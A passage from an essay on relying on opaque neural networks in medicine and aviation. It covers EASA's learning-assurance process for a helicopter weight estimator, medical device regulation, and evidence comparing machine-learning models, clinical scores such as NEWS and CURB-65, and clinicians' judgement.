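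How well this reply works depends on what the network predicts. Suppose it estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving two years with surgery and a 60% chance without it. The patient can decide whether ten percentage points are worth a long recovery. If the output is just "operate", someone has already made that decision, perhaps the developers who chose the training target or the doctors whose past choices the network learned to copy. Even when a risk estimate is well calibrated, doctors can disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a premature baby at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. So doctors who are justified in believing a prediction still have to justify what they do about it.

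Another reply is that doctors' own thinking is opaque. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their motives and invent reasons afterwards. A surgeon who recommends an operation may sincerely cite the scan when the real influence was a patient who died last month. If patients accept such advice, it seems inconsistent to reject a network because it can't give its reasons.

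This is a good argument against holding networks to a higher standard than unaided judgement. But a patient can question the surgeon, who may change the recommendation in response. The argument also doesn't apply to written procedures. The points in CURB-65 are the same whatever the doctor is thinking, so the opacity of intuition is as much a reason to use the score as to use a network.

Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide part of the explainability that autonomy requires. A doctor could tell a patient how often the network has been right about similar people, which is roughly what doctors say about lithium. But knowing that rate would not help the man whose hearing aid was out when the doctor recorded him as confused, because he needs to know whether the mistake affected his result.

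### What to require before relying on a network

A hospital that relied on proven performance would define a network's task as narrowly as a drug's label defines what the drug treats. On this view, the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma came from how the models were used, because nobody had tested whether predictions of death in hospital could identify patients who would be safe at home. This explanation is correct, but it would not have helped a team that had not noticed that these were different questions.

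The developers would next test the network on data from several places and look for conditions in which it fails. Each hospital would then check it on its own patients before relying on it, for example by running it on live data without showing doctors its predictions. Undark reports that Anna Goldenberg's team in Toronto was considering such a trial for a model that predicts cardiac arrests. The team could then compare the predictions with what doctors did, at no risk to patients.

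A silent run can't show whether the predictions help, because nobody acts on them. Finding out takes a prospective trial, in which researchers follow patients from the start and compare care with and without the network. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Undark that if such trials succeed, there is every reason to use the models, even if doctors have no idea why they work. The trial should compare the network with the best manual method as well as doctors' usual practice, because under premise 5 the network must beat every transparent alternative. After the trial, the hospital would keep monitoring error rates and retest the network whenever equipment or treatment changed.

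These requirements often favour a manual method. If CURB-65 does as well as a network in a trial, the network saves no extra lives and the score is easier to check. A small clinic with too few cases to validate a network would also do better with a score that has already proved reliable in similar clinics. No trial is needed to show that adding the weights of a helicopter's crew, fuel and payload gives their combined weight, although someone still has to check the figures.

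This position is hardest to defend for tasks where even very rare failures are unacceptable. Suppose a network that guides landings makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent test approaches. By the usual 95% standard, that record is compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, an airline making 100 landings a day would have a serious error about every ten days.

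## The case for networks inside engineered limits

An airline can't run enough test landings to rule out every rare, serious error, and no engineer can find such errors by reading a network's weights. Certification engineers, who assemble the evidence that regulators need before approving an aircraft, would still accept a network as long as its task is narrow, its developers justify the data and the training, and the rest of the aircraft can handle the network's errors.

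The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out this position in the most detail. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence about data and training. This evidence comes from planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model will perform as required on new data. The guidance covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval.

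Engineers draw the development of ordinary aircraft software as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process for learned models looks like a W. Engineers work down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to a tested model. They then work down again to the code that will run on the aircraft, and up to tests on the aircraft's computer.

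The helicopter weight estimator shows what each step involves. Airbus Helicopters wants a more accurate weight estimate than the pessimistic manual sum, to improve terrain warnings and to calculate how much life a part has left. Valot and colleagues assume the estimator would be at design assurance level C.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

The developers begin by describing who will use the system, for what, and in which conditions. From this they derive the network's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain can include details that matter only to the network, such as how much the aircraft's vibration blurs a camera's picture. It can also exclude some of the conditions in which the aircraft flies, if the network performs poorly in them.

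They also have to define a correct output. For a program that adds up weights, a requirement can give the exact answer for any set of inputs. No obvious formula connects Valot and colleagues' flight data with the helicopter's weight, so they set statistical limits instead. The mean error must be less than 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, which is 67.5 kg for a helicopter with a limit of 2,250 kg. The estimates must also account for more than 80% of the variance in the true weights.

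The network takes in 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps half a second apart, for a total of 350 numbers from about 12 seconds of takeoff. A separate check marks the estimate as invalid if any parameter is below its minimum or above its maximum. Some of the check's rules combine parameters, for example by rejecting any case in which one is below a certain value while another is above its own limit. Engineers can use such rules to exclude conditions for which they had too few training flights or in which the network performed poorly.

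This check is itself a manual method. A similar check might have stopped the LED network from classifying motors as lamps if the motors' readings fell outside the range for lamps. But it can't catch a wrong reading within the permitted range. If the permitted speeds run from 0 to 90 metres per second and a faulty sensor sticks at 30, the reading passes. Airbus's design therefore includes a second detector, a model that learns what ordinary flight data look like and flags unusual combinations. Valot and colleagues have left its development for later work.

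### Data that match the domain

Before developers collect data, EASA asks them to specify where the data must come from, how accurate the data must be and how people should label them. The developers then divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for judging the chosen version. No example in the test set may appear in the other two. If the developers change the model after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

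The data must also cover the whole domain, in the right proportions. EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bands and counting the examples in every combination of bands. This works well for two or three parameters. With 14 parameters and five bands for each, there are about 6.1 billion combinations, far more than the 2,110 samples in the weight estimator's test set.

EASA asks that the final check on a model's performance cover every pair of parameters. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, which gives 2,275 combinations of bands, and each flight falls into 91 of them. A few thousand flights could cover them all but still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as high altitude, low speed and high engine power. EASA acknowledges that in most cases, judging whether data are complete takes extensive expert work.

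### Training and testing the model

Before training, the developers record the network's structure, the measure of error they will reduce and the results they expect. They then train several versions and compare them on the validation set. EASA lets them choose a simpler model over the most accurate one if it meets the requirements, since simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain. A team could therefore follow the whole process and end up with the kind of transparent model that Rudin recommends.

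The weight estimator is a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step it calculates

new memory = keep × old memory + add × new information

where "keep" and "add" are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network works out from the current inputs and its previous output. With an old memory of 0.5, new information of 1, "keep" at 0.9 and "add" at 0.2, the new memory is 0.65. Valot and colleagues also cut off the new information at 0 and 1, so the memory can grow by at most 1 per step and can never exceed 25. The limit makes it easier to prove that the calculation will not produce a number too large for the aircraft's computer to store.

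They prove this by putting ranges through the network instead of single values. In the toy network for blood pressure, if each arm's reading lies between 0 and 30, then L − R must lie between −30 and 30, and the first unit's output between 0 and 30. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a range for every number in the network. The proof covers every input within those ranges, which no set of tests could do, but it shows only that the numbers will fit in the computer, not that the estimated weight is right.

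EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than it did in development. One classic formula for the gap between the two error rates is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The complexity of the model family, d, is the largest number of examples that its models could label in every possible way. If d is 10,000, N is 100,000 and δ is 1%, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 2% of its training cases might therefore be wrong on 57% in service. Reducing the limit to about three points would take 100 million examples. EASA accepts that for large models such as neural networks, these limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

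Developers can get a tighter limit on the error rate from the test set, because that calculation doesn't depend on the network's complexity. With 10,000 independent test cases, a standard inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured rate, with 99% confidence. This assumes the cases in service come from the same conditions as the test cases.

Valot and colleagues used a test set and required a 99% probability that the mean error over all possible flights in the domain lies within 5% of the test figure. A network with a mean error of 3% in the test could thus have a true mean error of 3.15%. To check the requirement, they drew errors at random from the test results, with repeats allowed, and calculated the mean. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the mean depended on which flights were in the test set. The mean error in the test was 1.9% of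 maximum takeoff weight, and the upper end of the 99% interval was below 2%. The estimates accounted for 84.9% of the variance, with a lower limit above 82.8%.

### Moving the network to the aircraft

Developers train a network on ordinary computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware, which may round numbers differently. Valot and colleagues required the two versions' outputs to match bit for bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on the test set. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation, so it rounded once where the original rounded twice. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

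Software at level C also has to satisfy DO-178C's rule about tracing code to detailed requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues saw as the obstacle for networks above level D. Valot and colleagues address this rule by storing the weights in a data file, separate from the code. Reviewers can trace each multiplication and addition to a written description of the network, and a checksum shows whether the weights have been altered. Airbus could also retrain the network without rewriting the code. However, the trace ends at the data file, so reviewers can confirm that the aircraft carries the weights training produced but can't tell what any of them contributes to the estimate.

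In the last part of EASA's W-shaped development process, the company repeats the performance tests on the converted model, then tests it on the aircraft's computer with the sensors connected. After approval, EASA expects the company to keep recording data and check for declining performance. A model approved for one airport may need new approval before an operator uses it at another.

### What an average error leaves open

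Valot and colleagues set no limit on the error for a single flight. Over 1,000 flights of the 2,250 kg helicopter, a network could misestimate the weight by 1.5%, or 34 kg, on 995 flights and by 25%, or about 560 kg, on the other five. Its mean error would be only 1.6%. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 6% of the maximum, its estimates would account for about 85% of the variance. The network would meet both requirements, but the crew would get no warning on those five flights if the inputs looked normal.

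The confidence interval doesn't help here, because it shows only how precisely the engineers know the average. They would probably notice the problem, since a test set of 2,110 flights would contain about ten of these large errors, but the requirements wouldn't oblige them to fix it. They could add a rule that, for example, no more than one flight in 10,000 may have an error above 10%, though proving that the network meets it would take far more test flights.

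The design also restricts the network's output to between the helicopter's operational empty weight and its maximum takeoff weight. This prevents absurd estimates, but it means that the output can't show an overload. For the helicopter whose manual sum came to 2,255 kg, the network's estimate would have been 2,250 kg at most. It would have come only after takeoff had begun, too late to unload anything.

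So the estimator may suit terrain warnings and maintenance, but it can't replace adding up the weights before the flight. It could still be a useful check on that total. If the paperwork gives 1,900 kg and the network estimates 2,200 kg, someone may have left out some cargo.

### Why evidence grows with reliance

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much work people hand over to them. Its 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) described the full scale in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors.

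| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Informs or advises | Makes the decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | Has authority to decide and act | Monitors from a distance, or is not involved |

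Level 2 includes a system that manages the aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot handles its attitude.

The conference paper argues that the evidence required for a system should be proportional to the risk and to how much people rely on it. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. Suppose a network sorts photographs of engine blades so that an inspector sees the most suspicious ones first. If the inspector still examines every photograph, a bad ranking only wastes time. But if the inspector looks only at the top 50, a cracked blade ranked 51st goes back into service, so the airline needs good evidence that the network rarely ranks a cracked blade too low.

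The amount of evidence required depends on the design assurance level as well as the AI level, because the AI level doesn't measure how much harm an error could do. EASA notes that a system can be safety-critical even at the bottom of Level 1, where it only adds to what a person perceives. A false altitude reading could cause a crash even if the pilot makes every decision.

Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will at first accept networks only at level C or below. This would rule out the LED classifier for emergency lights, which its developers placed at level A. Aircraft designers can often assign a component a lower level when the system has an independent backup, but EASA does not yet allow this for learned components. It treats backups as an extra precaution for when engineers can't explain or verify the network well enough. For example, a conventional system can monitor the network's output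 and take over, or the crew can switch the network off.

### Where aviation's rules stand

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but the agency was already applying the first two to projects, according to its 2023 AI roadmap. It did this through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular aircraft or system.

EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that a second, due in 2026, would build the specifications into the regulations for each part of aviation.

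On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and symbolic AI (which reasons from knowledge people have written down).

Companies will also need an industry standard for learned models, equivalent to DO-178C for ordinary software. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing one, named ED-324 and ARP6983. They opened a draft for consultation in 2025, and Valot and colleagues still describe the work as ongoing in 2026. The draft does not yet cover unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, so it would not apply to Airbus's planned detector for unusual flights.

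In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap describes the FAA's plans but does not give manufacturers an approved way to certify a network.

### Learned devices in medicine

Medical regulators must oversee networks that companies want to keep improving. In the United States, a network that fails the FDA's independent-review test remains a medical device, and a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

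Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, these plans should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of a network that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it for a new scanner. The protocol could require a sensitivity of at least 90% on a fixed set of new images, with no more false alarms than before. The company can release the retrained network without another application if it passes; otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. The company could not use the plan to start selling the network as a test for tuberculosis, because that would change the device's intended use.

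This arrangement has the same logic as an operational design domain, in that the regulator approves limits in advance and the manufacturer may act within them. It also has the same weakness, since the protocol will detect only the kinds of deterioration its designers anticipated.

The EU's AI Act treats a network as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and give users clear instructions. It must also make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties resemble EASA's objectives, but the Act has no equivalent of EASA's W-shaped process, which sets the order for producing the evidence.

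Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of the duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as software that ranks emergency calls, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to aircraft only indirectly, because the Act requires the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that requirement.

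### Whether a documented process proves safety

A company can complete every step of the W-shaped process and still produce an unsafe network. Holloway and Graydon found gaps even in the reasoning of DO-178C, and engineers have much less experience with learned models than with conventional software. EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. It sees promise in mathematical proofs of a network's robustness, but notes that they seem limited to small regions around particular inputs.

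If the pneumonia project's team had followed the process, it would have had to describe the conditions in which doctors would use the model, then check that its data came from those conditions. That check could have exposed the mismatch between home and hospital before training began, without anyone needing to examine the model's weights or know anything about asthma.

But the comparison works only if the team describes the conditions well. If it had written "adults with pneumonia", the hospital records would have passed. Careful engineers can also set different limits for the same system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, derives an operational design domain for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. This domain was more detailed than those others had defined for the same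 use. A regulator who approved one of the earlier domains would have approved a test plan that described the conditions the network had to handle in less detail.

The process is therefore better at exposing missing work than at establishing how often a network will fail. Regulators seem to recognise this, since they exclude the most critical functions and ask for backups where other evidence falls short. An independent backup can protect the aircraft even if the developers made mistakes in the data, training and tests, but only if something detects that the network is wrong. In the imaginary example of 1,000 flights, the estimator's domain check would not have rejected any of the five bad estimates, because their inputs were normal.

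### Whether the burden costs lives

Some people worry about the opposite mistake of keeping out a network that would have made flying safer. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported that aviation companies were assessing whether the costs of complying with EASA's proposal would slow development.

Suppose a network that improved terrain warnings would prevent two fatal helicopter accidents a year, and its own errors would cause one every ten years. Delaying it for three years of extra certification work would allow six accidents it would have prevented, while avoiding an expected 0.3 accidents it would have caused. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of Proposed Issue 03, certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the lives it might save.

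The same summary describes EASA's proposed remedy, called net safety benefit. If a company can show that its system makes operations safer overall, a board at the agency could lower the required assurance level by one step, unless a failure would be catastrophic. The proposal also lets companies gather evidence by running a system in "shadow operations", much as a hospital can run a network silently before doctors use it.

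The two accidents a year in the example are a forecast about a network that nobody has yet validated. If the developers are wrong about its errors, they are probably wrong about its benefits too, and they would find out through the same work that causes the delay. A company could also exaggerate the benefit to get easier treatment, which is a good reason to require evidence of it first and to limit the concession to one step.

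EASA reports that high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit knowledge. Such a system may be less accurate than a neural network on some tasks, but experts can inspect the knowledge it uses.

The harm from delaying a network depends on what people would use in the meantime. Pilots already have the manual sum, so keeping the network out of that job causes no deaths. Delaying a better terrain warning can do harm if the existing one relies on a poor estimate of the aircraft's weight, because crews must use the worse warning until the new one arrives.

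## Accuracy in medicine: networks, clinical scores and clinicians

A hospital that decides against a neural network can instead use a written score, a transparent model fitted to past cases, or a doctor's unaided judgement. How much accuracy it loses depends on which it chooses. Researchers have compared networks with scores, scores with doctors, and networks with doctors, but a hospital can infer little about one of these comparisons from the results of another.

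### Logistic regression and machine learning on the same tables

For several years, the standard reference was *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (2019), by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues. They collected 71 studies that had predicted yes-or-no medical outcomes with both logistic regression and machine learning, such as neural networks or large sets of decision trees. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. The other 137 showed signs of bias, such as an unfair or unclear way of testing the two models. In those, machine learning seemed better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

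The review had little evidence on any measure except AUC. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration, and only one assessed whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

More recent reviews of particular diseases have mostly reached the same conclusion. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) covers patients who have had a heart attack. Complex models, including deep neural networks, did very well on the patients they were trained on. On validation data, they scored 0.76 on a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen, while logistic regression scored 0.80.

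*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviews models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit when doctors reopen a blocked artery in the brain. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review attributes the wider spread to small samples and overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data. An AUC of 0.98 from a small study should therefore be checked in a larger one.

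*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) found virtually identical discrimination and calibration for logistic regression and three methods based on decision trees. The paper attributes this to the risk of high blood pressure rising fairly steadily with age and weight. If every extra ten years of age multiplies the odds by about the same amount, logistic regression already captures the relationship, and any further patterns a more flexible model fits are mostly noise.

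Flexible models also need more data. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest, which averages many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many events (such as deaths) per input as logistic regression. Suppose a regression with ten inputs needs 200 deaths to give stable results. If 4% of patients die of the disease, researchers would need records of 5,000 patients. With 20 times as many events per input, the random forest would need 4,000 deaths, which would require records of 100,000 patients. Few hospitals have that many patients with one disease. Simple models can be unstable too, and Hu and colleagues report that 73% of the logistic regressions in another review used fewer patients than experts recommend.

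These reviews support Rudin's claim that doctors can usually use a transparent model for tabular data without losing accuracy. But the reviews mostly compare models fitted to data, and a score whose points an expert assigned could still be less accurate than those models.

### Early-warning scores on hospital wards

The best evidence on expert scores comes from hospital wards, where nurses use early-warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. According to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, it combines breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness into a total from 0 to 20. Acute hospitals and ambulance services in England must now use the updated version, NEWS2.

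Under NEWS2, an alert patient who takes 22 breaths a minute gets two points. An oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, a heart rate of 104 and a temperature of 38.4°C add one point each. If the blood pressure is normal, the total is five, the usual threshold for moderate risk. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that experts designed NEWS2 from clinical experience. The score omits age, frailty and laboratory results.

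*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. NEWS, NEWS2 and the older MEWS are simple sums of points. The other three are commercial products that the paper classes as AI. The study measured how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

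| Score | Type | AUC | Alerts followed by death or intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial AI | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Simple points | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Simple points | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS | Simple points | 0.757 | 8.2% |

For the last column, the team set each score's threshold to match the sensitivity of NEWS at five points, about 50%. The sensitivity of MEWS changes so much from one threshold to the next that the closest match was 44%, which makes its figure look better than it would at 50%.

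NEWS was more accurate than the Epic index, the most widely available of the commercial scores, and about as accurate as the Rothman Index, but eCART was clearly better than NEWS. Over whole hospital stays, eCART at its lower threshold would have raised alerts for 73,761 patients and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 who got worse. NEWS would have caught 66 more, but with alerts for 41,540 more patients. It would also have given earlier warning, with a median of 31 hours against 22. At the higher threshold, eCART would have caught 1,473 more patients than NEWS with fewer alerts, and given 11 hours' warning instead of 8.

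eCART is not a neural network. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the total is about as hard for a doctor to follow as a network's. So an opaque model can be much more accurate than a good manual score, even on tabular data. This doesn't contradict Rudin, because Edelson and colleagues did not test a transparent model with eCART's inputs.

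The researchers attribute part of eCART's lead to its inputs, which number dozens more than those of NEWS. Two of the most important are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. A patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat may trigger NEWS alerts day after day, whereas a model that also uses trends can detect that nothing has changed. Experts might close some of the gap by adding a few such items to a written score, but nurses would find it harder to calculate by hand.

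The study may overstate the size of the gap. Its authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care, whereas the team calculated eCART and the simple scores afterwards from records. If a nurse responded to a high Epic score and the patient recovered, the study would count a useful alert as a false one. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes such responses a less likely explanation for the gap. In two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt, the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS, although these studies defined deterioration differently.

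Fitted models also outperformed points-based scores in older research. *MultiCardioNet* describes a review of six studies in which statistical and machine-learning models had an average AUC of 0.80, against 0.73 for simple scores. With the models, staff had to assess 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with 7.1 with the simple scores. The paper also describes a small neural network that used only four vital signs and reached an AUC of 0.814, while logistic regression and three other methods scored between 0.762 and 0.781. This is one of the few cases in which a network did best with so few inputs. However, it was predicting a high value of another bedside score, which is based partly on breathing rate and blood pressure. The network was therefore to some extent predicting its own inputs, which may be easier than predicting a death.

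None of these comparisons shows how many deaths a better score would prevent. Edelson and colleagues say they don't know whether the scores identified patients whom staff were not already worried about. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a systematic review had found only one trial that randomly assigned individual patients to care with or without an early-warning score. In that trial, the score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care.

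### Written rules and experts' judgement

A doctor without a score must weigh the same facts mentally. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

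*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies. A prediction counted as mechanical if it came from a fixed rule, whether a computer or a clerk applied it. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than the experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts' were substantially better in 6–16%. The result did not depend on how experienced the experts were. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which many of them would have expected to give them an advantage.

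Many of these rules used weights fitted to data, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that an expert can write a good rule without such fitting. Robyn Dawes tested cruder rules in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He converted the inputs to a common scale, decided whether each should count for or against the outcome, and added them with equal weights.

In two of Dawes's examples, the equal-weight rule predicted better than people did. In the first, people predicted the grades of graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect. The equal-weight rule had a correlation of 0.60. A regression with fitted weights scored 0.57 on new cases, so fitting the weights did not improve the predictions. Fitting did help in the second example, where psychologists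 used a personality test to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. The psychologists averaged 0.28, the equal-weight rule scored 0.34, and the regression scored 0.46.

The exact weights in a formula often matter little. Suppose the ideal formula is 2x + y, where x and y are unrelated and vary by the same amount. Using x + y instead halves the relative weight of x, but the two totals still have a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95. If x and y have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.98. An expert who picks relevant items and gets their directions right therefore achieves most of the accuracy of the ideal formula, and a score with equal points, like CURB-65, loses less accuracy than its crudeness suggests.

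The experts seem to have more trouble combining the facts than choosing them. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy, then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' ratings of the individual features did predict survival.

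People are also inconsistent. In the grades example, Dawes reports that formulas built to imitate the judges had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges themselves. The formulas had no information that the judges lacked. They did better because they applied the same weights to every student, which the judges failed to do when they were tired, distracted or focused on one detail.

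### The fact that the formula omits

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then abandon the 90% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data or to be worth including as a variable.

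A pneumonia patient who scores zero on CURB-65 would usually go home, but a doctor would hesitate to send the patient home after a recent bone marrow transplant, which weakens the immune system. The score has no item for transplants. A neural network may have the same gap, because it can't use a fact that is missing from its inputs, and it learns little from one that appears in only a few training cases.

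Experts risk treating ordinary details as good reasons to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a yes-or-no answer and is right 80% of the time. A doctor who overrules it in ten typical cases will, on average, correct two mistakes and introduce eight. Overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks. Overruling it because of a transplant might meet that standard, but overruling it because the patient seems well probably wouldn't. If missing a sick patient is much worse than a false alarm, the doctor can reasonably overrule a reassuring answer on weaker evidence, though this will cause more false alarms.

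### When intuition deserves reliance

Some experts have intuitions worth following. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for such intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that certain signs reliably precede certain events, and the expert must have had long practice in them, with prompt and clear feedback. They warned against judging an intuition by the expert's confidence, since people can feel equally sure when these conditions don't hold.

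Nurses in neonatal intensive care have sometimes been able to tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests confirmed it. They can learn to do this because the signs recur, they watch the babies for hours at a time, and they find out within a day or two whether they were right. A doctor who estimates whether a patient will be alive in five years has much less chance to learn, because the outcome depends partly on later events and the doctor may have moved to another hospital by the time it is known.

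The same doctor can be trustworthy on one prediction and not on another. An anaesthetist sees within minutes whether a dose has lowered a patient's blood pressure. A radiologist who misses a small tumour may never find out, because another hospital may diagnose it two years later. If radiologists routinely received reports of the cancers they had missed, their judgement would be more likely to improve.

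In *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*, Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026) compared six neurosurgeons with a Bayesian network at predicting how long patients would live after focused radiation treatment for cancer that had spread to the brain. Feedback on such predictions is slow. The neurosurgeons had between 6 and 25 years of experience. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts affect which others, with probabilities attached, and is not a neural network. An algorithm proposed the links in this one, an expert neurosurgeon adjusted them, and the probabilities came from the records of 1,390 patients.

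The surgeons tended to predict that patients would die sooner than they did, while the model's errors were more evenly spread around zero. Both failed to identify the patients who lived unusually long. Both used the same facts, such as whether the patient had tumours outside the brain, and these probably didn't include whatever set the long survivors apart. A more complicated model with the same inputs might have missed them too. The study included only patients who had died, so it may also have left out some of the longest survivors.

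### Networks and radiologists in breast screening

Networks have a clearer advantage with images than with the already measured facts used in the comparisons so far. The largest randomised trial of a network in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the network sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist could read most of the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

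*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for more than 105,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. They are a good test because they include tumours that the radiologists missed.

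| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial succeeded. The true effect could still be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

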